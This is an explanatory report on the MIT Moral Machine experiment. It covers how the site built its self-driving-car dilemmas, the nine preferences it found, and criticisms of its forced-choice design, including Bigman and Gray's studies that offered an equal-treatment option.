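# The Moral Machine experiment and the pitfalls of surveying people's moral expectations of automated systems

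## What the Moral Machine asked and what it found

Surveys of moral expectations measure what people think an automated system should do in a given situation. A current example concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, deleting files or making payments. Someone tells an agent to tidy a folder that holds duplicates, old drafts and some files that nobody has opened for years. It is unclear from the instruction whether the agent may permanently delete any of them without asking first, and a researcher wants to know how many people think it may.

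Getting a trustworthy number from that question takes decisions about wording, answer options, respondents and arithmetic, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. The largest earlier attempt to measure what people expect of automated systems is the Moral Machine, a website that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), published in Nature, reports the results. Visitors to the site chose who should die when a self-driving car's brakes failed. The site collected stated preferences, as a survey about the folder would. These are what people say should happen in a described case, as opposed to what they do in a real one.

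### From trolleys to cars

The dilemmas on the site are based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in moral philosophy. An empty trolley is rolling out of control towards five people on the track. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Should the bystander pull the lever? Philippa Foot introduced an early version in an article that grew out of a dispute about abortion, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added variants, including the one with the lever. In another well-known variant, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the trolley's path.

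Both cases set five lives against one. Awad (2017) notes in *Moral Machine*, the master's thesis he wrote about the site while helping to run it, that most people would pull the lever but most would not push the man. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths ought to do both. Philosophers use such pairs of cases to test a general principle against people's intuitions about particular situations, while psychologists use them to find out how people actually judge.

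Real cases are rare, but they exist. *Survey Polls the World*, Scientific American's October 2018 news report on the study, recalls a truck driver in Ithaca, New York, whose brakes failed on a hill in 2014 and who had to choose between hitting a group of construction workers and hitting a café. He steered into the café and killed a bartender. He had seconds to decide, but the philosopher Patrick Lin, who had no part in the study, told the magazine that car companies are "scripting out these decisions one to five years in advance". This is the main difference between the old puzzle and the new one. Nobody blames a panicking driver for lacking a principle, but software that handles the situation contains some rule for it, whether or not anyone thought hard about the rule.

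Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, argued for studying such rules by survey. With millions of self-driving cars on the road, they argued, even very unlikely events will sometimes happen, and programmers have to write instructions for them in any case. They then ran six online surveys of people in the United States. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants approved of the self-sacrificing car and wanted other people to own it, but they were less inclined to buy one themselves. A later survey asked people to imagine riding with a family member and rate how likely they were to buy each car, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more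 people.

Another argument for studying the dilemmas comes from ordinary driving. A car that drives between a truck and a cyclist has to leave more room on one side or the other, and each choice moves a little risk from one person to another. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would reduce the deaths to 15 passengers and five cyclists, and another to one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs kill 20 people, so safety alone cannot decide between them. This argument is better than the one from rare crashes because cars distribute risk in this way all the time. But it is less closely linked to the website, where every outcome was certain death for one group or the other. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that their data do not solve the statistical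 version of the problem and offer the data as a starting point for studying it.

### Why the authors polled the public

Awad and colleagues' reason for asking the public, rather than leaving the matter to engineers or ethicists, is that people have to buy these cars, or at least put up with them on the road. If ethicists agreed on a solution and citizens rejected it, the ethicists' work would be "useless", since citizens would refuse the cars and go without their benefits. They conclude that anyone devising ethics for AI must be "at least cognizant of public morality". According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page on the experiment, such studies can also help manufacturers and regulators understand what may undermine trust in driverless cars.

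The argument is about public acceptance and does not assume that the majority has special insight into right and wrong. A regulator could agree with all of it and still overrule the majority, having learned only how much explaining the decision would require.

The team also wanted to get people talking. In *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, an interview six years after the launch, Edmond Awad described a "dual goal" of collecting data and making people aware that machines were beginning to make moral decisions. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza write that they wanted to give a public conversation some facts to start from. They deny that MIT was gathering votes to program cars, as headlines had suggested, and say they were neither recommending the data for training real cars nor trying to replace moral philosophy.

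The Nature article is less modest in places. Awad and colleagues say that the three strongest preferences may count as "essential building blocks for machine ethics", then weaken this in the same sentence to "essential topics" for policymakers to consider. Much of the later dispute about the study concerns whether its results are building blocks for machine ethics or only topics to consider.

### How the site came about

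About six months before the launch, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan met in a bakery near MIT to discuss a follow-up to their surveys. Rahwan took the idea of a website to Awad and Sohan Dsouza, who built it. Awad and Dsouza say they modelled the site on personality quizzes and designed it so that people would want to share it. They expected it to be a modest companion to the paper on the social dilemma, which Science published on 23 June 2016, the day the site opened. The site crashed after thirty minutes, while Awad and Dsouza were flying to a conference in Chicago, and they could do nothing until they landed.

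More waves of visitors followed in early October 2016, as the site reached the front page of Reddit twice and YouTube performers with very large audiences filmed themselves playing it. Awad and Dsouza watched these players grow more uneasy as they went on, because each new scene undermined the rules they had worked out from earlier ones. Some Reddit users proposed simple rules, such as always minimising harm or always making the passengers bear the risk. Others asked why the car could not just stop.

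Awad and colleagues needed a crowd of respondents because they wanted to vary nine attributes at once and compare countries, and no conventional sample would have been large enough. An attribute is a feature of a scenario that researchers vary, such as the age of the people at risk. An ordinary survey varies two or three, while varying nine produces millions of possible scenes.

Awad admitted in *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust* that some design decisions "were not ideal for a scientific experiment" and were made to reach more people. For instance, the team would have liked to learn much more about its participants, but kept questions and text to a minimum so that visitors would not leave.

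### One session

The main part of the site, which the team called Judge mode, presented 13 dilemmas in a row. Each consisted of two pictures side by side and the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In a dilemma reproduced in the Nature article, one picture shows the car staying on course and killing two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. The other shows it swerving and killing its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors could answer only by clicking on one of the pictures, and had no time limit.

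Skull icons marked the characters who would die, and a button under each picture opened a written description for users who could not identify the characters. After each choice, a short animation played, which Awad says was meant to let people clear their minds before the next dilemma. Each dilemma had a new set of characters, in groups of one to five, drawn from 20 that included a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas each tested one of six attributes while three further attributes also varied, and the remaining dilemma was entirely random.

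Visitors could think as much or as little as they liked. Awad and colleagues point out that one person might weigh all nine attributes while another might follow a rule such as always letting the car go straight on. The two could click on the same picture for different reasons, and the data would not show which reason each person had.

After the thirteenth dilemma, visitors saw a results page, a feature borrowed from personality quizzes. It showed which character they had spared most often and which they had sacrificed most often. Below that were nine horizontal scales, one per attribute, each with a marker for the visitor and another for the average of all users so far. Visitors could share the page, play again, or follow a link to withdraw from the research. Anyone who played again had already seen how other people answered, so Awad and colleagues repeated their analysis on first sessions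 only to check whether this mattered. They found the same preferences in the same order.

From October 2016 the site also asked visitors, either before or after the results page, whether they would help the researchers understand their decisions. Those who agreed saw an optional survey about their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. They could also use nine sliders to show how much they thought each attribute mattered. Four more questions covered attitudes to machines, including how willing people were to buy a self-driving car and how much they believed their decisions would help to program one. The Nature article does not analyse the slider responses, but this report discusses them below.

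Elsewhere on the site, visitors could design dilemmas of their own and discuss those of others. The Nature results rest on Judge mode.

### The size of the response

The published analysis covers the 18 months from the launch to 20 December 2017. In that time, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories made 39.61 million decisions on the site. Of these visitors, 492,921 completed the optional survey. The site started in English only and was available in ten languages by March 2017. It stayed open after the period analysed, and by the time of the interview *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, from around 2022, the totals had grown to 100 million decisions and about eight million people.

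The well-known figure of 40 million is a count of clicks, about 17 per person, or a little more than one full session each. The figure of 233 places includes every place where someone made at least one decision. Awad and colleagues compared countries only if they had at least 100 respondents, and 130 countries did. The largest national group had 448,125.

### The nine preferences

Awad and colleagues ranked the nine attributes by how much more often people spared characters on one side of an attribute than on the other, averaged over everything else in the scenes. For age, the difference in probability was 0.49 in favour of the young. One of the two groups always survived, so people spared the younger group in roughly three out of four such choices. The table lists all nine attributes in order, with the paper's own description of how strong each preference was.

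| Rank | Attribute | What people tended to choose | Strength, in the authors' words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Species | Humans over pets | Among the strongest |
| 2 | Number | More lives over fewer | Among the strongest |
| 3 | Age | The young over the elderly | Among the strongest |
| 4 | Law | Pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers | Moderate |
| 5 | Social status | Higher status over lower, such as executives over homeless people | Weaker but clear |
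| 6 | Fitness | The fit over the less fit | Weaker but clear |
| 7 | Gender | Women over men | Weaker but clear |
| 8 | Relation to the car | Pedestrians over passengers | Weak |
| 9 | Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | Too weak to matter much for policy |

"The Moral Machine experiment" singles out the first three preferences in the table, which are to spare humans, to spare more lives and to spare the young. Most accounts of the study repeat these three, but stopping there is partly a matter of judgement. Scientific American included the next two rows, reporting that people "strongly preferred" law-abiding pedestrians to jaywalkers, and people with briefcases to people in tattered coats. The magazine also reported that people had no bias towards inaction, whereas the bottom row of the published ranking shows a slight preference for letting the car stay on course.

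The difference is small in practice. In the accepted manuscript of the Nature article, Awad and colleagues wrote that the preferences for pedestrians and for staying on course "seem too weak to be fully relevant for policy debates". The printed version omits that sentence, but the remark shows that they did not regard all nine items in their ranking as findings of the same kind, although the ranking can give readers that impression.

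Awad and colleagues also compared each character, alone, with an ordinary adult man or woman. A girl's probability of being spared was 0.15 higher than the adult's. The four characters people spared most were a baby in a stroller, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. Cats ranked last, just below criminals, who ranked below dogs. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia who has written on the ethics of crashes, told Scientific American that ranking dogs above criminals was an example of the public suggesting something unethical.

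Different kinds of people mostly had the same preferences. Among those who took the optional survey, none of the six personal characteristics reversed a preference. For example, men and women both favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly. Countries fell into three broad clusters, which differed mainly in how strong each preference was.

However, a moderate average can reflect either a moderate opinion that most people share or a split between two camps, and the neglected sliders suggest that some of these averages reflect a split. The sliders let users say directly how much an attribute mattered to them. In preliminary results, Awad found that users divided over fitness into those who would strictly save the fit and those who considered fitness irrelevant. They divided over social status in the same way. On obeying the law, users agreed on the direction but differed in degree.

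The researcher in the folder case wants to know what share of people would let the agent delete files without asking. The Moral Machine ranking instead gives the average effect of each of nine considerations on a choice between two groups. If some people think permanent deletion is fine and others think it is out of the question, an average of their answers matches neither view.

### The main criticisms

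Critics have raised three objections to the study since its publication. The first is that the respondents were volunteers who found a popular website, not a sample drawn from a defined population, and most were men in their twenties and thirties with some college education. The second is that each question offered only two outcomes, with no option to choose neither, treat both alike or say it depends. A visitor who thought age or status should play no part therefore could not express that opinion. The third is that the totals from an online game are no basis for policy on whose life a machine should protect, however many people play.

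## Choosing the question and the situations

A survey about an automated system can ask what the respondent would do, what the machine should do, what the respondent thinks most people expect, or what the machine is permitted to do. One person can give a different answer to each of these similar-sounding questions about the same case.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes a motorcyclist skidding across a road towards a crowd on the pavement. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist slides into the pedestrians and kills them. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, the collision kills the motorcyclist but deflects the skid, leaving the pedestrians unharmed. The table shows what one reasonable person might answer.

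| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| What would you do at the wheel? | Brake. I couldn't bring myself to drive into someone. |
| What should the car do? | Accelerate, because fewer people would die. |
| What do most people expect the car to do? | Brake, because braking is what cars do in an emergency. |
| What is the car permitted to do? | Either. |

These answers are consistent. My answers about what I would do and what others expect are predictions, and I could be wrong about both. My answers about what the car should do and what it may do are moral judgements, but only the question about what it may do allows more than one acceptable action. Keeling thinks the car may brake, because requiring it to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding.

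Asking what a system should do can lead to different conclusions from asking what it may do. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say the car should accelerate and 40 say it should brake. All 100 might still agree that braking is allowed, so the split doesn't show that a car that braked would offend the majority. The researcher with the cluttered folder wants to know whether the agent may delete files without asking, so a question about what the agent should ideally do would give her the wrong number.

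Awad and colleagues asked visitors to the Moral Machine what the machine should do, but they describe the answers more loosely. They write that they need to "gauge social expectations", and that visitors clicked on the outcome they found preferable. In their supplementary material, visitors pick the outcome they consider "most acceptable". Someone can find an outcome acceptable without preferring it, and can prefer it without expecting anyone else to. These differences matter when Awad and colleagues predict a "strong backlash" if a car that gives children no special protection sacrifices some. That prediction is about what people will refuse to tolerate, which visitors to the site didn't report.

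Later users of the data have changed the question again. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, presents a Moral Machine dilemma with the words "Which outcome do you choose?"

Survey designers must also choose whether to ask about one event or a rule. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) objects that the Moral Machine keeps the viewpoint of a single driver and only replaces the driver with a machine. Unlike one driver's swerve, a manufacturer's instruction applies in every car that runs the software. People might accept a particular swerve but reject a general policy of swerving in such cases.

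### How the site built its dilemmas

The program that built the scenes chose from 20 characters: a man, a woman, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a large man, a large woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog, a cat, and male and female executives, athletes and doctors. For each session it generated 13 dilemmas, two on each of six dimensions and one entirely random, and varied their order. Awad and colleagues give the rule for each dimension and the number of distinct line-ups it allows.

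| Dimension | The two groups | Distinct line-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Pets against the same number of humans | 193,038 |
| Social value | Lower-ranked characters against the same number of higher-ranked ones | 58,547 |
| Gender | Female characters against their male counterparts | 791 |
| Age | Younger characters against older ones of the same sex | 461 |
| Fitness | Less fit characters against fitter ones of the same sex | 461 |
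| Number | A group against the same group plus one to four others | 1,168,629 |

The line-ups add up to 1,421,927. For each one, the program also randomised three other attributes. The first was which group would die if the car stayed on course (two options). The second was whether one group was in the car, the other was, or both were on the crossing (three options). The third was whether there were no crossing signals, or a given group was crossing legally or illegally (three options). Multiplying the line-ups by 2 × 3 × 3 gives 25,594,686 scenarios, the "26 million" of the published article.

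Most visitors saw less variety than you would expect from that figure. Number dilemmas make up 82% of the possible scenarios, but only two of the 13 dilemmas in each session were number dilemmas, the same as for every other dimension. They therefore account for about six million of the 39.61 million decisions. There are some 21 million possible number dilemmas, so no visitor can have seen most of them. Age had only 8,298 possible dilemmas, so visitors judged each of those more than 700 times on average.

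*SimBench* reproduces the written description of a dilemma that fits the rule for age, and its construction can be traced backwards:

1. The program picks a number of pairs from one to five. Here it picked three.
2. It draws that many pairs from a list of six, with repeats allowed. The list is boy and man, girl and woman, man and elderly man, woman and elderly woman, boy and elderly man, girl and elderly woman. Here it drew girl and woman, boy and elderly man, woman and elderly woman.
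3. It puts the younger member of each pair in one group and the older member in the other. A girl, a boy and a woman now face a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman.
4. It places the groups. The younger group is on the crossing ahead and the older group is in the car. Staying on course kills the pedestrians, while swerving into a concrete barrier kills the passengers.
5. It adds crossing signals or leaves them out. The description mentions none.

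The count of 461 comes from the same procedure. Each of five places holds one of the six pairs or nothing. Ignoring order, there are 462 ways to fill the places, and excluding the one that leaves them all empty gives 461.

A visitor who chose to swerve in this dilemma spared the younger group, but also spared pedestrians over passengers and rejected staying on course. Nobody can tell from one answer which of these mattered to the visitor. Across many dilemmas, the program put the younger group in the car as often as the older group, so the other considerations should average out.

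The rules also limit what researchers can learn from the clicks. Age dilemmas always have equal numbers on both sides, and in number dilemmas the larger group always contains the smaller one, so outside the random dilemma nobody had to weigh one child against two elderly people, or one person against five dogs. Awad and colleagues, replying to a critique in 2020, defended their method as a way to measure moral priorities "when pitted against each other". It does this well for age against lawful crossing, but the evidence on age against the number of lives, perhaps the comparison a policymaker would most like to see, comes from one dilemma in 13.

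### What the scenes took for granted

Every outcome in the main dilemmas involved certain death, and the only icon used for a character's fate was a skull, "for simplicity". The team had also drawn icons for injury and for an unknown fate, which people could use when they designed their own dilemmas elsewhere on the site. In the main dilemmas, the car could also identify everyone perfectly, including whether a pedestrian was a doctor or a criminal, and the site didn't prompt visitors to question how. The characters were strangers, since the site never asked visitors to imagine that one of them was a spouse or child.

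The experiment had to represent social status with characters that people could recognise from a small picture. The generator had three levels of "social value": homeless people and criminals at the bottom, ordinary men and women in the middle, and executives, doctors and pregnant women at the top. For the published ranking, Awad and colleagues compared only homeless people with executives, to get "a cleaner focus on social status". The result therefore describes one contrast between two extreme occupations or circumstances, and treating it as a general preference for the well-off over the poor is an extrapolation.

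Awad and colleagues concede that it is "technologically unrealistic" to assume that outcomes are certain and recognition is perfect, but say these assumptions were necessary to keep the project tractable. They add that their earlier work had found no strong effect of relationships on moral preferences, though only among Americans.

The defence is partly convincing. Letting each of the two groups face death, injury or an unknown fate would increase the number of scenarios from 26 million to about 230 million. But the team never needed an answer to every scenario, as the unseen number dilemmas show. The harder limit was probably that visitors had to take in a scene quickly enough to want another. Probabilities would have made the pictures slower to read and the game less fun to share.

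### Are the cases too unlike driving?

Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023), in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, argue that researchers cannot use dilemmas of this type to learn how people judge real traffic. They draw on Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), who found that popular trolley problems fall short on three kinds of realism. A study has experimental realism if participants take it seriously, psychological realism if it triggers the mental processes they would use in real life, and mundane realism if its events resemble everyday ones.

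On the first two complaints, Cecchini and colleagues point out that some people find trolley cases funny, and they suspect a "video game effect" when visitors choose between an old woman and an infant, but they offer no measurement from the site itself. Awad and Dsouza describe players who grew more uneasy as they went on, which suggests that at least some took the task seriously. The complaint about mundane realism is harder to answer, because a brake failure that forces a choice between two groups of people is remote from most people's driving.

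Probability is a separate difficulty, and Schuessler (2024) devotes a whole paper to it, *The probability problems of the Moral Machine Experiment*. Krügel, writing on the ethics of risk, complains that deterministic dilemmas still dominate the discussion of self-driving cars, although traffic involves risk. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, whom Keeling quotes, go further and hold that reasoning about risk is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes.

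Keeling's answer uses the standard model of decisions under risk. For each action, the car multiplies the moral value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected value = Σ (probability of outcome × moral value of outcome)

It then picks the action with the highest total. Dilemmas whose outcomes are certain cannot supply the probabilities, but they can help settle what the moral value should include, such as harm, responsibility for the crash, or the difference between killing someone and letting them die. Keeling compares these dilemmas to the ideal gas law, which describes idealized gases but is still useful for real ones.

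This defends philosophers' use of such cases better than it defends the Moral Machine's. Suppose that staying on course carries a 50% chance of killing an elderly passenger, and swerving carries a 10% chance of killing a child. A car programmed to weigh the two lives equally would swerve. It would stay on course only if it were programmed to give the child's life more than five times as much weight. To program this car, an engineer needs to know how much more people value the child's life, but the Moral Machine recorded only how often they chose to spare the younger group. A difference of 0.49 in the chance of being spared is compatible with people valuing the child's life twice as much or 50 times as much.

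In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) consider another defence of using far-fetched cases. Philosophers often learn more from comparing responses to two similar cases than from the response to a single far-fetched one. If large populations show the same contrast, the strangeness of each case may not matter. Paulo and colleagues think the Moral Machine could use this defence in principle, perhaps after small changes to its design, and that the dispute concerns nearly all thought experiments in ethics. The site's randomisation provides many such contrasts. They can show that lawful crossing affects people's answers, but they may not show whether it would have the same effect on a wet road with an unclear view of the signal.

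### How rare is too rare?

Many engineers would say that these cases never happen. Awad and colleagues reply, as Bonnefon and colleagues did before them, that cars need a rule for them however rare they are.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that cars could face a real choice of this kind. He argues that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to be in such a dilemma, while a car going fast enough to be in one probably lacks the control to choose who gets hurt. Cecchini and colleagues discuss a related worry, that a malfunctioning car could not carry out its ethical settings. The car in the Moral Machine has an unusual malfunction in which the brakes fail completely but the steering and vision still work perfectly.

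The reply that a rule is needed still holds despite these doubts, because a car in trouble will do something. But that rule could be as simple as "brake hard and stay in your lane", which covers every dilemma on the site without mentioning anyone's age. Showing that the public should help decide among more detailed rules would require showing that cars will sometimes be able to follow them.

Driverless taxis have now been in some real crashes. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, has to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarises one such report from Los Angeles in July 2026, in which a car hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo. Another Machine Record entry describes a crash in Miami Beach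 that month, in which a driver making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a Waymo that had already stopped.

Other reports from 2026 are similar. *Man dies after being hit by car* (CBS News, 2026) covers an August death in Dallas, where a car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) describes a crash later that month in which a human driver rear-ended a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. In Atlanta in October, a turning truck's trailer touched a stationary Waymo, and in Phoenix in November, a speeding car hit one stopped at an intersection.

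None of these six accounts describes software choosing between victims, and in three of them the Waymo was standing still. But they are far from proving that such choices never arise. Six crashes are too few to estimate a rate, and the company writes the federal reports itself. The reports cover movements and injuries, not the alternatives the software considered. Awad and colleagues note a similar problem with human drivers, because people who die cannot report a dilemma and survivors may not have realised they were in one.

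The Denver crash does involve a small trade-off like the one in driving between a truck and a cyclist, because braking for a pedestrian puts the people in the car at risk from anyone following too closely. Ordinary road conditions have also caused Waymo more serious regulatory trouble than any dilemma in these reports. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways, which the company attributed to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

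This supports Cecchini and colleagues' proposal to study everyday traffic instead. They would place participants in virtual-reality scenes and vary the driver's character and intentions, the action, and its consequences. A follow-up by Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, announced by NC State (2025), applied this three-part model to written descriptions of everyday, low-stakes driving. Virtual-reality studies would reach far fewer people than an online survey that spreads through shared links, because participants need to put on a headset. But both designs cover situations that respondents have been in and decisions that cars make every day.

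### Which attributes to put on offer

Researchers also decide which differences between people respondents can consider when choosing whom to save. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) object that the Moral Machine had no option to treat people equally. The site did not test race, religion or disability, but they also consider what would have happened if it had made visitors choose between killing black people and killing white people. The totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but that would not have shown that the visitors wanted to share the road with racist cars.

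Bigman and Gray apply the same reasoning to the attributes the site did include. If a racial preference in the totals would show prejudice and shouldn't guide programming, it is hard to see why a preference for executives, women or athletes should be treated differently. Cecchini and colleagues likewise think gender, status and body shape probably activated visitors' implicit biases.

Awad and colleagues concede much of this for status. In their reply, they say that choices in the dilemmas may show "an implicit bias against lower-status victims", and that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. They add that policymakers are extremely unlikely to propose discrimination by status. In a footnote to their supplementary material, they say that "social value" refers to widespread perceptions, and that they do not endorse valuing some people above others.

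These disclaimers are sincere, but they leave the purpose of the status question unclear. A psychologist studying prejudice has good reason to ask about status, or even race, but a researcher studying how people think a car should behave has much less reason to if nobody would program the car based on the answer. The site asked about status in the same way as lawful crossing, and the results ranked the two together, so the ranking doesn't show that lawful crossing is a candidate for a rule and status is not.

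Age is the difficult case. In 2017, the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving ruled out any distinction based on personal features, including age. Awad and colleagues answer that officials who follow this rule should know how strongly people favour children, because they will have to explain their decision. That is a good reason to ask about age, provided the researchers say beforehand that they are measuring likely opposition to a rule. It doesn't work well for race, because officials shouldn't accommodate a racist majority even if a survey found one.

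Researchers could also ask people which attributes to include before building any scenarios. Gros (2025) develops a method for finding out which moral attributes society thinks a self-driving car should take into account. Researchers would still need to use judgement, since the public may suggest attributes that the law forbids, but their own initial list would not be mistaken for the public's.

What a survey leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Zvolenszky (2025) argues in *MIT's Moral Machine Experiment* that the focus on what a fully self-driving car should do drew attention away from partly automated cars, in which a human and a machine share responsibility. She calls this shift "a major loss" for society, policymaking and research.

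## Choosing the answers people may give

Suppose the researcher with the cluttered folder asks a forced-choice question, one with only two possible answers: the agent deletes the old files, or it leaves everything alone. Someone who thinks the agent should ask first has to pick one of them, and she will be counted as holding a view she doesn't hold. The damage is small if few people think as she does, but the researcher can't tell from the totals how many do.

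### What a click leaves out

Every dilemma on the Moral Machine was a forced choice. Suppose a man is crossing straight ahead of the car and a woman is in the other lane. Anna wants to save women. Ben and Carla both think gender is irrelevant, but Ben always lets the car stay on course, while Carla clicks at random. Anna and Ben click on the same picture, and Carla does too half the time.

Each session had two gender dilemmas, with the group in the car's path picked at random. Ben would have spared women both times in a quarter of sessions and men both times in another quarter, so in half of all sessions he would have appeared to have a preference. Over millions of sessions these accidents cancel out, so people like Ben and Carla don't bias the average toward either gender, but this also makes them impossible to count.

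The Moral Machine experiment reported a difference of 0.49 in favour of sparing the young, a figure that could hide a majority who think age should play no part. The figure would be the same if everyone leaned mildly towards sparing the young, or if 49% of people always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age.

### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray, who objected to the choice of attributes, ran three studies to find out how many people would ignore such attributes if they could say so. For the first, they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They matched both samples to the national population on age, gender and ethnicity, but later relaxed the age quotas and ended up with somewhat too few older people. They removed 647 participants who failed at least one attention check, which left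 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. One check asked whether the survey had included an option to treat people equally, so anyone who had overlooked that option was removed.

Bigman and Gray replaced the pictures with eight general questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's attributes except species. They randomly assigned 1,129 participants to a version with two answers to each question. For age, the answers were that self-driving cars should kill children and save elderly people, or kill elderly people and save children. The other 1,223 participants could also answer that the cars should treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

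Participants given two answers leaned the same way as visitors to the Moral Machine on the attributes tested. For example, 87.7% chose to save women over men. Among those given three answers, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. If the two groups were alike, as random assignment should ensure, at least 85 people in 100 would save women when given two answers but ask for equal treatment when given three. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to six of the remaining seven questions. The exception was the question about the number of lives, where people still wanted the car to save more.

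The 87.7% figure is odd because gender ranked only seventh of nine in the Moral Machine's own results. The likely reason is that Bigman and Gray's question mentioned only gender. With nothing else to consider, participants with a slight preference gave the same answer as those with a firm conviction, so a large majority in a forced choice can consist mostly of people who barely care.

Bigman and Gray thought their third answer might be flawed because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. In their second study, with 843 Americans from the online work platform Mechanical Turk, they replaced it with an answer in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Most participants still chose this answer for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). It was no longer the most popular answer for obeying the law, where 53.1%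 preferred to spare people who were crossing legally.

In the third study, 993 people chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on what Bigman and Gray call structural features, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other car's decisions also depended on age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

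That is a striking majority, but it comes from another forced choice. Neither car suited someone who wanted cars to protect children but was appalled by a car that preferred the rich. We know such people exist because, in the second study, only 61.1% chose to ignore age, far fewer than chose to ignore gender or status. The vote on the two cars shows that people reject the personal features as a set, but it is weak evidence about any one of them.

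### The authors' reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that the method of measurement can affect the results and that visitors to their site had "no opportunity to explicitly express this preference for equality". But they think visitors could have expressed it indirectly. Every scene varied at least two attributes, so people who thought a car should ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided on other grounds. If millions had done so, age would have fallen to the bottom of the ranking.

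The arithmetic is right, and it implies that with a difference of 0.49, at most 51% of the choices about age can have come from people who ignored age, even if everyone else saved the young every time. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77.3% of respondents asked for equal treatment of young and old. Either the two sets of respondents held different views, or many people who would have endorsed equal treatment didn't apply it on the Moral Machine site. I find the second explanation easy to believe, because visitors would have had to work out, unprompted, that they could answer by ignoring the old man's age, and then keep ignoring it while looking at pictures drawn to make it obvious.

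The second part of the reply concerns wording. Awad and colleagues point out that the word "kill" appears in the first two of Bigman and Gray's answers but not in the third, which makes the third "instantly more attractive at a surface level". They suggest that it could just as accurately say the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". As evidence, they cite Bigman and Gray's own second study, in which the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions after the rewording.

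Differences between the samples may explain some of that fall, since the first study used matched samples from two countries and the second used American volunteers from a different platform. But the objection matters where the result was already close. Support for ignoring age fell from 77.3% to 61.1%, and the most common answer on the law changed. Support for ignoring gender fell only from 97.9% to 92.6%, and no plausible rewording would turn that into a majority for saving women.

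Awad and colleagues add that the two methods are hard to compare because one asked about general policies and the other about particular scenes. They wonder whether people have stable preferences, or only "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" that each method captures differently. That could well be true of age. But it does not justify the forced choice. Bigman and Gray's two-answer group also received general policy questions and still reproduced the Moral Machine's pattern, so within their experiment the difference came from offering a third answer.

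### What the sliders add

The reply also contains new data from the nine optional sliders that followed the dilemmas. The age slider had a baby at the left end and an elderly person at the right. Leaving the marker in the middle meant that neither should count for more. The midpoint had no wording, so the objection about a missing "kill" could not apply to it.

More than 99% of the people who saw this page moved at least one slider, 585,531 users in all. The most common final position was toward saving humans, larger groups, younger people and pedestrians crossing legally. It was the middle for gender, fitness, whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car swerved.

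Awad and colleagues conclude that the sliders confirm the four strong preferences and the four weak ones. They see a clear gap only for social status, where users favoured people of high status in their clicks but treated everyone alike on the sliders. This comparison is generous, because the Nature ranking shows a preference for saving women and the fit, whereas the most common view on the sliders was that neither gender nor fitness should matter. Both results can be called "weak", but a programmer would implement them differently.

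The sliders were also flawed as a check on users' earlier choices, because the site used those same choices to set where each slider started. It made a rough estimate of the user's preference and placed the slider there instead of in the middle. Someone who had mostly saved the young therefore found the age slider already on the side of the young, and could leave it there or nudge it a little.

To deal with this, Awad and colleagues repeated the plot for each slider using only the people who had moved it, and saw the same pattern. That helps, but people who move a marker from a suggested position may stop short of where they would have put it without a suggestion. The check also leaves out many people. For one of the nine sliders, only 190,862 users moved the marker, so about two thirds left it where the site had put it.

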